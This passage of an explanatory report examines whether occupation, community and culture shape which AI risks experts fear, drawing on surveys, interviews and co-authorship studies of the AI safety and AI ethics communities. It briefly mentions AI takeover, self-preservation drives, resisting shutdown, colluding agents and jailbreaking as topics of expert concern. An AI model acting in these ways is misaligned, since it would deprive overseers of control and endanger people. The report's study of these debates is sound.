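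### Disagreement within one community

The respondents belonged to the same small community and shared the unusual conviction that AI catastrophe was worth devoting a career to. Yet membership in that community did not predict which scenario a person thought most likely. This counts against a strong form of the thesis, in which social position determines what people fear.

Disagreement within groups also limits how much the differences between groups can explain. For example, two equally large communities might give misuse 15 and 35 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points in each. Each community's average would be 10 points from the overall average of 25, so the variance would be 100 between communities and 400 within them. Despite the 20-point gap between the averages, membership would explain only 100/500, or 20 percent, of the variance.

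This result does not rule out a weaker form of the thesis, in which position shifts the average view, because a survey of one community cannot test it. The respondents' positions also varied, since some did technical research and others studied policy, and the published results do not separate the two groups. The survey also assumed a catastrophe, so it did not ask whether one would happen, which is probably the question on which this community differs most from other people.

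The survey is now mainly of historical interest. Even then, 69 percent of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the best-known scenario, a takeover by a single superintelligent system, since their first year in the field. They had changed their views without changing fields, but views may have shifted across the whole community, as socialization would predict.

No later survey repeats the exercise exactly. The closest is *Big Picture AI Safety*, in which McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for the research organization FAR.AI between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted the story of a takeover by a misaligned system to some degree, and two explicitly rejected it. Alex Turner, one of the two, argued that language models had turned out to be good at understanding what people mean, unlike the AIs in older arguments, which took instructions literally, and thought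 an AI would take over only if a human asked it to. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1 percent and of extreme and lasting inequality at about 5 percent.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, feared that AI systems nobody could trust to follow social and legal rules would spread through banking and law until people lost confidence in those institutions, as in a bank run. One might expect this threat model from Hadfield's training. Turner's and Belrose's views are harder to predict from their work, since both did technical research on AI, as did several people who accepted the takeover story.

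McLean chose experts partly for their diversity of opinion, and could not get an interview with anyone from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential organization known for its pessimism. The counts therefore cannot show how common each view is. The interviews are more useful for comparing whom people blame and what they want done. Ajeya Cotra hoped that AI companies would test their models, notice a trend toward danger early, and have already written down which precautions they would take and which officials they would tell. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, described the conflict as "the AGI companies versus everyone else" and wanted the public to put pressure on governments. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks.)

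Cotra's plan resembles what cultural theory predicts for hierarchists, and Elmore's language matches what it predicts for an enclave. But Elmore also wanted governments to have emergency powers to shut down data centers, which fits the theory less well, and two people are too few to confirm it.

A February 2026 survey suggests that this community's priorities have been shifting. It covered 59 people who attended a summit for leaders in existential risk and agreed to share their answers. Forty-three wanted their community to put more effort into preventing "AI-enabled human takeover", in which people use AI to seize lasting power. Respondents leaned slightly toward putting less effort into preventing takeover by misaligned AI, though those who expected AGI by 2032 wanted more and those who expected it later wanted less. Some may have wanted less because the problem already gets plenty of effort,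 so the answers do not show that anyone had come to think such a takeover less likely.

One respondent's reasoning was the kind that *Risk and Culture* describes. This person argued that national security agencies would probably deal with AI-assisted bioterrorism, so the community should worry more about authoritarian rule, which was likely to come from those same agencies. A critic of the survey objected that the organizers had selected guests who shared an outlook and had recommended memos arguing for this priority. The organizers replied that attendees' votes had soon determined which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. If the critic is right, the survey results reflect a community teaching its members what to fear.

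### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

To compare occupations, a survey has to include people outside the safety community. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Participants rated their agreement with nine statements about AI and said how well they knew terms from machine learning and AI safety.

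Field concluded that experts hold one of two worldviews. Those who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. Those who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" expect advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation and think researchers should be concerned. These are opinions about AI, so they are not worldviews in Douglas's sense.

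The evidence for two camps is a set of correlations between the statements. People spread evenly along a single scale from unworried to worried would produce such correlations too, as with the groups that Rafe and colleagues found among the public. Some of the beliefs also nearly imply others. Anyone who thinks AI will never have goals of its own has good reason to think that people can switch it off, with or without a cultural bias.

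A scale that runs from tool to agent also misses fears that don't depend on AI being an agent. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one participant said it was the idea that the risk comes from rogue AI instead of "slow structural harms to society". Another thought the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Both could see AI as a controllable tool and still be alarmed about it.

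The averages for three occupational groups, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), show where they differed.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
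| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups were small. The published averages fit 7 safety researchers, 14 people in industry and 55 academics, because every answer was a whole number and each average must therefore be a whole number divided by the size of the group. Field's occupation percentages fit a total of 86 people, so about 25 of the 111 participants apparently did not state their occupation.

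Safety researchers and academics differ by 1.70 points on whether catastrophic risks are overstated. The standard error of that gap is about 0.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even with such small groups. The gap between academics and industry researchers is 0.30 points, with a standard error of about 0.4, so it may be due to chance. Occupation explains roughly 20 percent of the variance in answers to this statement, far more than worldviews explained in the European studies of risk, but that falls to about 1 percent when the seven safety researchers are excluded.

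Those seven are a poor test of how a job affects people's beliefs, since hardly anyone would become an AI safety researcher while thinking the risks were overstated. Dake's egalitarian scale had a similar problem, because it included some of the fears it was supposed to predict. Most of the seven had also taken part in the same program, the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, where Field carried out the survey.

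The three groups had similar expectations about self-preservation, and all leaned toward thinking that technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks. People in industry were the least inclined to call safety work a waste of time. A simple account based on financial interest would predict the opposite, although this gap too could be due to chance.

### Does unfamiliarity explain the skeptics?

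Field suggests that some experts are skeptical because they do not know AI safety research. One of its central ideas is instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three percent of participants had at most heard of the term. Another concept is scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among participants who knew about it, 15 percent thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others.

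These links are weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlates at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which is about 5 percent of the variance. The seven safety researchers could account for most of that correlation. Based on the published averages, being a safety researcher correlates at about −0.43 with the belief. If it also correlated at 0.5 with knowing the term, the whole sample would show a correlation of about −0.2 between familiarity and the belief, even if familiarity made no difference among the other respondents.

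The causation may also run the other way, because people who worry about a danger read about it. Those who attend events on the subject are an extreme case. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at such an event at Harvard gave, before it began, an average probability of 50.5 percent that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2 percent. The two groups differed in many ways, as did the wording and dates of the surveys, but a gap this large shows that interest in a danger can be strongly associated with belief in it.

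Field's survey included a small experiment in which each participant read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention extinction. Opinions hardly changed. Field takes this as a sign of robust worldviews, which fits poorly with the suggestion that skepticism comes from not having read enough. However, the passages were short, and the result does not show that a course on AI safety would fail to persuade skeptics.

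Each group knew its own literature best. Safety researchers knew less than academics about some harder ideas in machine learning, so a skeptic could reply that the worried people are the ones who need to read more. The surveys on nuclear waste are ambiguous in the same way, though in those the better-informed people saw less risk.

### What comes to mind first

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London analyzed survey responses from 4,260 people who had recently posted papers on AI and related subjects. The survey ran in June and July 2024 and included the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered.

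Software for finding topics in text gave poor results, so the team sorted the answers by hand. One researcher drew up categories from a tenth of the answers, and the others helped revise them into a final list of 51. Each answer could go into up to three categories. Karanam, the primary coder, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgment shaped the categories. The table lists the four most common worries and some others relevant to the three families of threat. The last column is this report's interpretation, since the team did not use these families.

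| Worry | Share of answers | Closest family of threat |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Misuse |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% | Partly misuse |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | Mostly misuse |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% | Structural |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Rogue agent |
| Power concentration | 3.9% | Structural |
| Inequality | 3.8% | Structural |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Rogue agent |
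| Development driven by profit | 3.2% | Structural |
| Superintelligent or sentient AI | 2.0% | Rogue agent |

O'Donovan and colleagues emphasize how few people (3 percent) named existential risk, which came sixteenth. That figure depends on how finely the team divided the answers. Karanam also says that it "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about the control of advanced AI. The three rogue-agent categories in the table add up to 9.4 percent, although the true share is probably lower because some answers will be in more than one category. Rogue agents were therefore the main worry of only a small minority. Structural worries also look rare one by one, but the four listed add up to as much as 18 percent.

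An open question like this shows what researchers pay attention to, but it is a poor measure of how likely they think each risk is. Each person could name only one main worry, so if every researcher had feared extinction second most, the survey would have recorded nobody who feared it. People also tend to name what they have seen recently, and by 2024 respondents could have seen fake videos but not a superintelligence.

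In 2023, the median estimate among AI researchers who gave a probability of extinction was 5 percent. Someone who holds that estimate can consistently say that misinformation worries them most, since it is already happening. Most people do not choose their worries by multiplying probability by magnitude, as in the engineers' formula R = P × M. Someone who did would probably worry more about extinction, because a 5 percent chance of eight billion deaths is an expected loss of 400 million lives, more than almost anyone would attribute to misinformation.

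Surveys that ask for a probability of extinction have the opposite problem. They ask about a danger that respondents might never have raised themselves, and the answers are then treated as expert judgments. O'Donovan and colleagues make this criticism of the 2023 survey and point out that the organization behind it focuses on existential risk. Their own project also had a purpose. It was part of a program on public voices in AI and set out to compare researchers' views with the public's, according to the record of their full report, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). Each team chose the method that suited its interests and got a striking number from it. The two numbers do not conflict, since researchers can give extinction a 5 percent chance and rarely think about it.

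Structured exercises can produce yet another ranking of risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts put dangerous AI capabilities and the centralization of power among the most important risks.

### Blaming the users

Nearly a quarter of the answers in the UCL survey mentioned malicious, incorrect, excessive or uncritical use of AI. O'Donovan and colleagues note that respondents with these worries treat the technology and its makers as neutral and see its users as the problem. Another 5.4 percent worried that the public does not understand AI. Fewer named faults in the technology itself or in its developers, such as unexplained decisions, concentrated power or the pursuit of profit.

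Researchers' concern about misuse fits Douglas's idea that groups locate danger outside themselves, but other results from the same survey weaken this reading. Two thirds of the researchers agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world effects, and a majority thought industry had too much influence over the priorities of AI research. When given a list of possible harms, researchers also chose the same top three as the British public had in an earlier survey: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public has no profession to protect, so researchers may worry about misuse simply because it is common.

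### Employer, gender and belief in AGI

The UCL respondents' fears differed little by employer. Karanam reports that similar shares of respondents in universities and industry named existential risk. Those in industry were more likely to name hype (7 percent, compared with 4 percent at universities and research organizations) and jobs (9 percent, compared with 7). They almost never named AI's environmental harms, while 2 percent of those at universities did. They were also more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

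The environmental result is what we would expect from financial interest, since their employers pay for the data centers. The result on hype is more surprising because exaggerated promises help firms raise money, but the staff who have to deliver on those promises may resent them. Some of these gaps will also be due to chance. The team examined answers by employer, gender and three kinds of opinion. If it compared all 51 categories each time, it made 255 comparisons, and about 13 of them would look statistically significant by chance alone.

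The difference between men and women is more reliable. Eight percent of women and 4 percent of men named bias as their main worry. With so many respondents, a gap of this size would rarely arise by chance. McClain and colleagues had found the same pattern among the experts in Pew's survey.

Researchers' fears varied most with what they expected AI to become, and less with their type of employer. About half agreed that AGI is inevitable. Of these, 5 percent named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of those who disagreed. Hype was the main worry for 2 percent of those who agreed and 10 percent of those who disagreed.

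O'Donovan and colleagues did not compare disciplines. Their respondents worked in 92 countries, but the paper reports a comparison only for Britain, whose researchers did not differ markedly from the rest on any major issue. All the respondents had published and answered the survey in English, so it could have missed national differences.

### Inside the AI companies

If expectations about AI shape people's fears, social position could still shape those expectations. Field returned to this question with Raymond Douglas and David Krueger in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In August and September 2025, they interviewed 25 researchers: seven at the companies that build the most advanced models, four who had left such companies, nine academics and five others. The interviews were about AI that does AI research and might therefore improve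 itself faster and faster.

Twenty of the 25 researchers named this as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about how close it was. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to it through gradual improvements, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Academics were also the most likely to have little concern about it.

The participants' explanations cover most of the reasons that could explain a gap between industry and university toxicologists. Some at the companies described selection, saying that "deep believers" leave universities to join the companies. Others described something like socialization. One said that leaders at their company raised the dangers of AI and encouraged staff to discuss them, while an academic said that colleagues who brought up such ideas risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Skeptics said that companies that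 depend on investors have a financial reason to exaggerate what their systems will do. One company researcher, however, thought academics avoided the subject for fear of losing funding.

The last explanation was that people inside the companies had better information. A researcher who had left one of them described watching progress from the inside as one argument after another for why it would stop proved false. This explanation has gained support since the interviews, because AI now does a growing share of the companies' own research. The people closest to the technology may have been right about its pace because they could see it, but that does not make them right about the dangers, which they disagreed about.

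The four former employees had mixed views on how clear the path was. Each was interviewed only once, after leaving, so their answers cannot show whether people keep a company's outlook after they leave.

These interviews seem to conflict with the UCL survey, in which university and industry researchers were equally unlikely to name existential risk. The results may differ because the survey's industry group included researchers in any kind of firm, from banks to chip makers, and few of them can have worked at the handful of companies in the interviews. If so, the relevant position is narrower than "works in industry", and surveys that use such broad categories will understate its influence. The interviews may instead exaggerate that influence. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, ten of them came through personal networks and recommendations, and Field coded the themes alone.

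Participants who agreed that automated research is dangerous had different threat models. Eighteen thought it would amplify other risks from AI. As one put it, "It just speeds up other threat models." Seventeen feared that laws and institutions would fall behind, and six raised the possibility that power would concentrate in whichever company or country automated research first.

### Disciplines in the Swedish press

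The best evidence on differences between disciplines comes from what academics chose to write in newspapers. For *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) found 74 opinion articles that were actually about AI in leading Swedish papers between 2000 and October 2023. Three of the researchers sorted these by whether the main argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term risk or no risk. Short-term risks were concrete problems, such as unreliable face recognition by the police, and long-term risks were hypothetical or existential.

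| Background of the authors | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 8 | 14 | 9 |
| Industry | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Industry and academic | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Non-governmental organization | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Political | 0 | 3 | 9 |

Academics wrote most of the articles on long-term risk, and politicians and campaigning organizations wrote none. Some of the printed rows do not add up to the totals that Bruinsma and colleagues give, but the contrast is clear enough.

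Mathematicians, economists and philosophers were the academics most likely to raise long-term risk. Computer science was the most common discipline, with 15 entries, of which 13 were about short-term risk and none were about long-term risk. Computer scientists wrote about the risks of their technology more often than most other academics did, but they chose different risks. This fits Douglas and Wildavsky's claim better than a simple difference in optimism would.

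These differences may come from training. A computer scientist who sees systems fail every day may think first of errors and bias, while philosophers and mathematicians are used to following arguments to conclusions about things nobody has observed. Field similarly contrasts an engineering approach, which starts with the faults of existing systems, with a philosophical one, which reasons abstractly about very advanced systems.

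These numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion about disciplines. One person wrote all four of the mathematicians' articles on long-term risk. The disciplines have 14 entries under long-term risk between them, but academics took part in only 10 such articles, so some of these authors must have written together. The apparent pattern across disciplines may come from one mathematician and a few colleagues. Academics also rarely write for newspapers, and those who do choose to, so the articles show what a few people wanted to tell the public more than what their disciplines believe.

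One of the researchers who coded the articles, Moa Johansson, had co-written two of them, including one whose title says that scaremongering about AI hides the real problems. The team disclosed this and had another coder classify both articles.

Unlike the Swedish computer scientists, who are silent on long-term risk, some prominent computer scientists elsewhere have discussed it publicly. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have warned that AI could endanger civilization, while Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them for work on deep neural networks, puts the chance of such a catastrophe below 1 percent.

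## The AI safety and AI ethics communities

Much of the public argument about AI is between two research communities that study the harm it could do. AI safety grew out of the problem of keeping very capable systems under human control, and its most distinctive concerns are rogue-agent threats. AI ethics studies bias, privacy, accountability and the power of the organizations that use AI, so most of its concerns are structural threats.

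The dispute between the two communities became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. More than 30,000 people signed it. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) recounts that some researchers who were also trying to reduce the harm AI does to society criticized the letter. They objected that it dwelt on speculative dangers and ignored damage the industry was already causing. Afterwards, people on each side often attributed the other side's fears to the kind of people who held them.

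### Who writes papers with whom

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) measured how often the two communities collaborate. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept 6,442 about AI safety or AI ethics. More than 80 percent of the collaborations they counted were within one community.

To sort the papers, they drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model discard papers whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics. A paper that matched only safety keywords counted as pure safety, one that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and anything else as mixed. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. They labeled each author in the same way, based on that author's papers.

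The keywords are a rough guide to what people fear. The safety list includes "reward hacking" and "loss of control", but also "testing" and "validation", so an engineer who makes image software work on blurry photographs can count as a safety researcher without having thought about rogue agents. The safety list covers weapons and the ethics list covers disinformation, though both are forms of misuse. In a trial on papers the researchers had labeled by hand, the keywords had false-positive rates of 41 percent for safety and 56 percent for ethics. The language model then removed irrelevant papers, but the labels still depended on the keywords.

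Two ethics conferences supplied about a fifth of the study's papers. AI safety has no equivalent conferences, and the study left out preprints and forum posts, where much safety work circulates. The "safety" half of the network therefore probably contains many ordinary machine-learning researchers with no connection to the community that wants to prevent an AI takeover.

Roytburg and Miller linked authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the sample. Of these links, 83.1 percent joined authors in the same community. If authors in two groups of this size had chosen their co-authors at random, the figure would have been about 50 percent.

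Some of that gap comes from the method. Suppose two people have each published two papers, one of which they wrote together. The joint paper supplies roughly half the evidence for each person's label, so their labels will tend to match even if neither person cares which community a co-author belongs to. Roytburg and Miller checked their result against networks with randomly shuffled labels, but shuffling cannot correct for this, because the shuffled labels don't depend on anyone's papers.

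The headline figure also has no separate category for mixed authors, who were 51 percent of the 4,564 people in the network. Of the links that involved a safety author, 73.5 percent led to another safety author, and the equivalent share for ethics was 68.2 percent. For every 100 links within safety, that implies about 77 within ethics and 36 between the two. Links within a group are then 177 out of 213, or 83.1 percent, which matches the headline figure exactly. This calculation assumes only two groups, so Roytburg and Miller must have either left out the mixed majority or assigned each of them to a side. The mixed majority makes the division look less tidy, but it doesn't prove harmony, because one stray keyword is enough to make an author mixed.

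They also concluded that the connection between the two communities depends on a few people. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety researchers and ethics researchers, and counted how many ran through the best-connected people. In their summary, they write that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections, but their results table ranks authors, not papers.

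| Measure | Actual network | Same network, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Safety–ethics chains through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Safety–ethics chains through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs within five steps of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% |

Shuffling the labels hardly changes the 5 percent figure. A few prolific authors sit on most of the routes through any network like this one, so the result is weak evidence about safety and ethics in particular. The number of steps between people is more informative, and it shows some separation between the communities. But two ethics researchers were less likely to be within five steps of each other (15.0 percent) than an ethics researcher and a safety researcher were. At seven steps, the gap between the communities was no longer statistically significant.

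### What each community writes about

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) sorts papers into ethics and safety by source instead of by keyword. The ethics collection contains all 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018. The safety collection contains 1,780 papers from an earlier review, from individual researchers and from 35 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. One of the two researchers read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three risks.

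This method is better at finding overlap, since a paper about jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) still counts as ethics if it appeared at an ethics conference. But conference reviewers choose papers partly by topic, so the collections may differ more than the people do. Nobody else coded the papers, so there is no measure of how often a second reader would have disagreed.

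Some risks appeared almost entirely in one collection. Only the ethics papers gave much attention to software that manages workers, people who cannot appeal against an automated decision, or the unequal effects of AI on the environment. The safety papers alone dealt with systems that improve themselves, agents that collude, and models whose written reasoning does not reflect how they reached an answer. At least seven kinds of risk appeared in both collections, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use.

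The two communities often want different things from the same research. Both study how to explain a model's decisions, but ethics researchers mostly want explanations so that people can hold someone accountable after a failure, while safety researchers want to prevent the failure. Ethics papers often involved the people affected by a system in its design, but safety papers almost never did. This difference fits cultural theory better than the communities' lists of risks do, because the theory predicts that egalitarians will prefer remedies that give decisions to the people affected. Training could also explain the difference, since social scientists learn to interview people and engineers learn to test systems.

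The abstracts in the two collections have also grown more alike over time, mainly because the safety abstracts became more like the ethics ones. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that this may only reflect AI writing tools making all scientific prose sound the same. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) offers a more substantial explanation, describing how AI safety took in subjects such as governance and system safety after critics called it narrow and ideologically uniform.

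### How AI safety recruits and funds its members

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024) examines how someone comes to join a community, which neither study of papers shows. It describes AI safety as an "epistemic community", meaning one with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. It finds that four activities sustain this community: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

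A typical recruit in their account is a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* (the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on machines that outthink people), and starts following online forums. The student decides to work on AI risk, takes a job building language models at a technology company, and reads the forums' safety research in the evenings. They invented the example but say it closely follows a path many people take.

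Shazeda Ahmed, who led the study, gave more detail about the AI safety community in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview on the podcast Overthink. Most members had studied computer science, engineering, mathematics, statistics or physics, and some had studied philosophy. They tended to have read the same few books. Many came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Its careers site, 80,000 Hours, ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are, and lists jobs working on them. The community's funding came from wealthy individuals and a handful of philanthropies, including the Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed until his exchange collapsed in 2022.

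Members are open about the recruiting. *Building the field of AI safety*, a post on the effective altruism movement's own forum, says a few dozen people worked full-time on the risks of advanced AI in 2017 and more than a thousand in 2025. It credits much of the growth to deliberate recruitment and training, and calls dedication to the cause "critical" for anyone who wants to help recruit and train people.

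This suggests both selection and socialization. A student who joins a reading group on *Superintelligence* is probably already curious about the danger, then spends months among people who take it seriously. But the study has no comparison group. Economists also share a reading list, and cancer researchers have charities, prizes and fellowships, so it is hard to say which of these practices are unusual. Ahmed is also a critic of the field, who described institutions in the interview that "so quickly fell for this hype", so readers can trust the descriptions more than the judgments. One description is favorable to the members, as Ahmed found most of the people interviewed "very earnest".

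### Is AI safety an enclave?

The AI safety community has only some of the traits Douglas attributes to enclaves: firm boundaries, few internal ranks, a distrust of outsiders and a fear of irreversible catastrophe.

The AI safety community has boundaries. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) uses the study by Ahmed and colleagues to describe close networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on trust and reputation. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a separate intellectual world that researchers built outside the universities. The community's name also marks a boundary. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out that the simplest definition would cover any research meant to reduce harm from AI, including most of AI ethics, but that people in the field do not use the term that way. Still, the boundaries are easy to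 cross. The community advertises for members, and Ahmed met people who wore effective altruism merchandise but said they were not really effective altruists.

The AI safety community is a poor match for Douglas's enclave on internal rank. Anyone can post on its forums and it has no formal hierarchy, but forecasters have track records, prize competitions have winners, and funders decide whose projects go ahead. Douglas associates open competition for reputation and money with individualists. An enclave also has to keep members it cannot pay, whereas Ahmed mentions salaries of perhaps $400,000 for alignment work (making AI pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic.

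The community's view of outsiders fits the enclave type even less well. An enclave should regard the leading AI companies as the enemy, yet 80,000 Hours has recommended jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the British government. Ahmed complains that members rarely question capitalism or the spread of AI through society and mostly accept that both will continue, whereas an egalitarian sect would accept neither. A commenter on *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, the forum version of McLean's interviews, identifies a faction that wants the community to be more independent of the AI companies. People who want to halt AI development altogether are closer to the enclave type, and Ahmed notes that they are not especially well funded.

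Fear of an irreversible catastrophe is the best match, since human extinction is as global and final as a danger can be. But the fear is much older than the community. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that as machines grew more capable, the catastrophe of their dominance would come "nearer and nearer". The community probably formed when people who already had this fear found one another, rather than inventing the danger to keep its members together.

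### The same test for AI ethics

Nobody has studied AI ethics the way Ahmed and colleagues studied AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note the lack of such research, so this half of the comparison relies on what ethics researchers write and where they publish.

The AI ethics community also has boundaries, with its own conferences, vocabulary and founding texts. Judging by the co-authorship figures, its members are about as likely as safety researchers to collaborate within their own community. Its values are egalitarian, but its university structure of professors, students and peer review makes it more hierarchical than an enclave should be.

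The AI ethics community's view of outsiders is much closer to the theory. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who introduced the special journal issue in which the study of AI safety appeared, as writing that "the power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" seem to limit what computer scientists can publish. In this account, the powerful center is to blame and also controls what people can say, so its critics have to meet elsewhere. Some ethics researchers reject any attempt at reconciliation with AI safety, and Bristow and colleagues describe part of the argument as one about the "moral impurity" of the other side's agenda, a phrase that recalls the taboos Douglas studied.

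The danger that AI ethics researchers describe fits the theory poorly. A biased hiring program harms one applicant after another, and a court or regulator can in principle correct it. Researchers usually stress that such harms are documented and happening now, so the threat is neither hidden nor final. The theory says that a cosmic threat and a corrupt center belong together, but AI safety has only the first and AI ethics only the second, so it does not describe either group very well.

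### Affluent men and apex predators

In the 2016 New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, Kate Crawford, then at Microsoft, called the worry about superintelligent machines a distraction from the discrimination that programmers were already building into software. In a passage reproduced by Boing Boing, Crawford wrote that the loudest voices in the debate were affluent white men, and that for them, perhaps, "the biggest threat is the rise of an artificially intelligent apex predator," while people who already face bias have more immediate threats to think about.

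The argument is that people notice the dangers that could affect them. Someone whom banks, employers and the police treat well has little to fear from a biased algorithm, but could still fear a danger that would overthrow everyone. Crawford had evidence that biased systems existed and could point to who was talking about superintelligence, but she wrote "perhaps" because the link between the two was a conjecture.

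Later surveys support part of this argument. Women who work on AI are more likely than men to name bias as their main worry. But some white men in the United States are unusually dismissive of other technological dangers, so privilege alone does not explain why the men Crawford describes take the danger of machines dominating people so seriously. Cave (2020) offers a possible reason in *The Problem with Intelligence*. Drawing on the history of intelligence testing, eugenics and colonialism, Cave argues that people who equate intelligence with dominance will expect a more intelligent machine to dominate them.

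One reply is that the case for rogue-agent threats does not need this equation, since a system could resist being switched off merely because that would stop it from finishing its task. Another is that an AI takeover would harm the poor too, so a person can fear it on everyone's behalf. According to Bristow and colleagues, ethics researchers answer that a group of similar people is badly placed to say what is in humanity's general interest.

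### A portrait of capitalism

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang gave a different explanation in a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*. A standard example of a rogue agent is a machine with a harmless goal, such as making paperclips or picking strawberries, that destroys everything in its way. Chiang wrote that technology companies behave the same way when they pursue growth and ignore the harm to everyone else. In his view, executives who imagine superintelligence are unknowingly describing unrestrained capitalism.

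Chiang's evidence is the resemblance between companies and the machines people fear. If that resemblance caused the fear, people who run or work for such companies should have the fear more often than others, but the University College London survey found no such gap between researchers in industry and in universities. Wiener, a professor, voiced the fear decades before Silicon Valley took its present form. The resemblance can also support the people Chiang criticizes. If companies made up of human beings and subject to laws already pursue the wrong goal and resist correction, that is a reason to expect trouble from machines that do the same thing faster.

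### Ideology and its ancestry

Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the philosopher Émile Torres made the broader charge in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) that the ideas behind the race to build artificial general intelligence descend from Anglo-American eugenics. The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Longtermism holds, roughly, that people in the far future matter as much as people alive today. Gebru and Torres say that the discriminatory attitudes of eugenics survive in the movement to build artificial general intelligence, and that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the people building it escape accountability.

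Historical evidence of this kind can show that ideas passed from one group to another, but not how many people hold them now. Bristow and colleagues note that even the critics are unsure how widely AI developers endorse the bundle. Ahmed found that some people in AI safety neither call themselves effective altruists nor believe in longtermism. Defenders argue that the acronym lumps together distinct ideas, and that preventing a disaster is worthwhile whatever else the people trying to prevent it believe.

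Gebru and Torres urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because engineers can write a safety procedure for a system with a known purpose but not for one that is supposed to do everything. This advice does not depend on the history, and someone whose main fear is rogue agents could agree with all of it.

### Who profits from the warnings

Critics also say that warnings about AI serve the companies that build it. Bristow and colleagues collect several versions of this argument. Talk of extinction advertises the product's power, which attracts investors and staff. It may lead to expensive rules that only established companies can afford. It also lets a company call for regulation of future systems while avoiding questions about copyright or surveillance today.

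People who want opposite things now make this charge. Ethics researchers make it because they want stricter rules on present harms. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put forward a plan for new AI laws, which David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). An egalitarian objects to companies writing the rules, while an individualist objects to the rules themselves. Sacks made his career as a technology investor, and investors have their own interest in light regulation.

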